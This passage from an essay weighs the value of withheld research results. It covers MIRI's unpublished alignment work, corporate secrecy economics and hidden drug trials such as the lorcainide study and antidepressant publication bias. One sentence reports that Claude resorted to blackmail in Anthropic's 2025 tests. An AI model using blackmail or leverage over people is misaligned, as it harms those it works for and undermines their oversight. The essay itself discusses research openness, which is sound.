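| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that the project failed | 70% | 15% |
| It failed after a thorough test of the theory | 20% | 5% |
| It failed before anyone could test the theory | 95% | 19% |

The bare announcement gives her little reason to change her mind about the theory. A detailed account could give her good reason to work on something else, or show her that the theory is still nearly as promising as she thought. MIRI might not know which row it belongs in, but an outsider who read about the experiments might.

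A short announcement can also mislead readers. Some readers of the 2020 update thought MIRI was abandoning its older theoretical work, and a staff member had to explain that it was scaling back only the newer directions. An alignment researcher later complained that many people had taken MIRI's apparent defeat to mean that any similar approach was doomed.

MIRI itself didn't think so. In another discussion, a staff member wrote that the 2017–2020 directions might still have a "tiny scrap of hope", just after saying that MIRI made sure somebody funded any alignment idea with that much hope, unless the idea already had plenty of money. By that standard, an outsider who independently took up MIRI's failed approach might deserve a grant, and she would use it much better if she knew what MIRI had tried.

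### Trusting the holder's judgement

Outsiders can't check whether a secret result was valuable. The commenter who defended withholding "big if true" ideas also said that he didn't know MIRI's secrets, so he couldn't tell whether it had been too cautious. During the 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked MIRI for a list of its projects and their costs, or at least the hours of work and general kind of project for those too dangerous to describe. Sabien answered that MIRI withheld a full list because it wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. He accepted that some donors would prefer to give elsewhere.

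MIRI's admission of failure is still credible, because it was embarrassing and could have cost the institute donations. But its researchers may have sincerely misjudged their own work. In 2018 they thought the new directions might eventually help with the whole list of basic alignment problems, and at the end of 2019 they still reported "steady progress". They may have been too hopeful then or too gloomy later. GCHQ seems to have underrated its own discovery of public-key cryptography, which it hesitated to use, and it apparently missed digital signatures altogether. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most published alignment proposals, so they would have said "not enough hope" about much of the field.

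Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to keep their best results secret. In "Little Patents and Big Secrets" (2004), James Anton and Dennis Yao modelled a firm that finds a cheaper way to make its product and has one competitor. If the firm describes the invention in a patent, the competitor learns that the firm has low costs and may respond by producing less. But it also learns how to copy the invention, and the patent may not hold up in court.

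In their model, the firm's best choice depends on the size of the invention. The competitor would gain too little from copying a small invention to risk paying damages, so the firm discloses it. The competitor does copy a medium-sized invention, and the damages it expects to pay work like a licence fee. When patents offer weak protection, the firm has too much to lose by fully disclosing a large invention, so it keeps much of it secret.

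A safety method that makes a chatbot more reliable could fit this model, and the reported embargo on "strategic" papers at Google DeepMind suggests that managers hold back work they consider important. But Anton and Yao's result is theoretical, and the firm in their model does better when its competitor doesn't have the invention. A company that worries about an AI catastrophe should want its competitors to have methods that prevent one. MIRI had no product to protect, so the model hardly applies to its secrets.

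### Hidden drug trials

Medicine has better evidence on the value of negative results, because some hidden trials later became public. In 1980 doctors in Nottingham ran a trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, in 95 people who had or might have had a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats can be fatal after a heart attack, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. About half the patients received lorcainide and the rest a placebo. Nine patients died on lorcainide and one on the placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time, but the doctors attributed it to chance. The drug's developer abandoned it for commercial reasons, and the doctors didn't publish the trial until 1993.

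Meanwhile, many doctors prescribed similar drugs to people who had survived heart attacks. The American government funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to test whether this helped. Its organisers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. The full results for these drugs, published in 1991, covered 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

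CAST can be seen as a partial rediscovery of the danger suggested by the Nottingham trial. Its evidence was much stronger, and it covered drugs that doctors were already using. But about 37 more patients in the drug group died than would have at the placebo group's rate. Outside the trial, the journalist Thomas Moore estimated in 1995 that drugs of this kind had killed tens of thousands of Americans, though such estimates are rough. When the Nottingham doctors finally published, they wrote that their results "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead". A trial of 95 people on a different drug wouldn't have settled the question, but it could have been a reason to start CAST sooner.

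The Nottingham doctors withheld a surprising result because they didn't believe it and nobody planned to sell the drug, not because it was a dangerous secret. The closed-door post gives a similarly benign explanation for unpublished safety work, but the Nottingham case shows that a result withheld for benign reasons can still be valuable.

The second case concerns many small failures. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 trials, involving 12,564 patients.

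| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, but the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. On average, the published articles made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full records did, with exaggerations of 11% to 69% for individual drugs. All 12 drugs still did better than placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's data. Together, the missing trials would have changed how well doctors believed the drugs worked, even though one more failed trial of an approved antidepressant might have seemed hardly worth publishing.

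New trials would not have corrected this if companies had again published mostly the successes. Turner and colleagues could measure the problem because companies had to register their trials with the FDA before knowing the results. AI safety has no equivalent register, so nobody outside the companies knows how many failed tests went unpublished for each published success.

The comparison with AI safety is limited in other ways too. A drug stays the same for decades, whereas developers replace their models every few months, so an old negative result may no longer apply. A safety method that failed on a small model in 2022 might work on a current one, and publishing the failure could put people off trying it again. Doctors were also giving the heart drugs to patients while the warning stayed hidden. Nobody was relying on MIRI's abandoned foundations for AI, so the main harm from hiding their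 failure was lost research time.

The medical cases are most relevant to safety methods that developers already use. If three companies privately find that a method fails and a fourth adopts it because of one encouraging paper, the hidden failures could matter a great deal.

### Value by reason for withholding

The likely value of a hidden result depends partly on why its holder withheld it. Results that would embarrass a company may be valuable because they reveal a fault in a product that people use. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, a commenter on the closed-door post regretted that news articles had vilified the model and in effect punished the company for its openness. Another company might keep such a finding to itself. Outsiders can often rediscover it by testing the released model, which is usually much easier than rebuilding a secret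 training method.

The table lists commercial and reputational motives separately, and has separate rows for half-formed ideas and failures. Its entries are judgements because nobody has a representative sample of withheld results.

| Reason for withholding | Likely value of the result | What rediscovery would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information hazard | Nothing in most cases, very high in a few | If the idea works, both its benefit and its danger; if it fails, a warning to others, provided the finder reports it |
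| Commercial advantage | Often high, especially for methods that make a product more reliable | Access for other developers and a test on other models |
| Reputation | Often high, because the result reveals a fault | A public warning that the company had reason not to give |
| Half-formed ideas | Low for most readers, high for a few | Possibly a clearer account, or a use the first group missed |
| Effort of writing up | Usually modest, more when others can combine many such results | A public version and some check on the original, at much greater cost than writing it up |
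| The result looked minor or the approach failed | Usually low alone, higher when pooled, occasionally serious | Better evidence about whether the approach fails, but only if the second group publishes |
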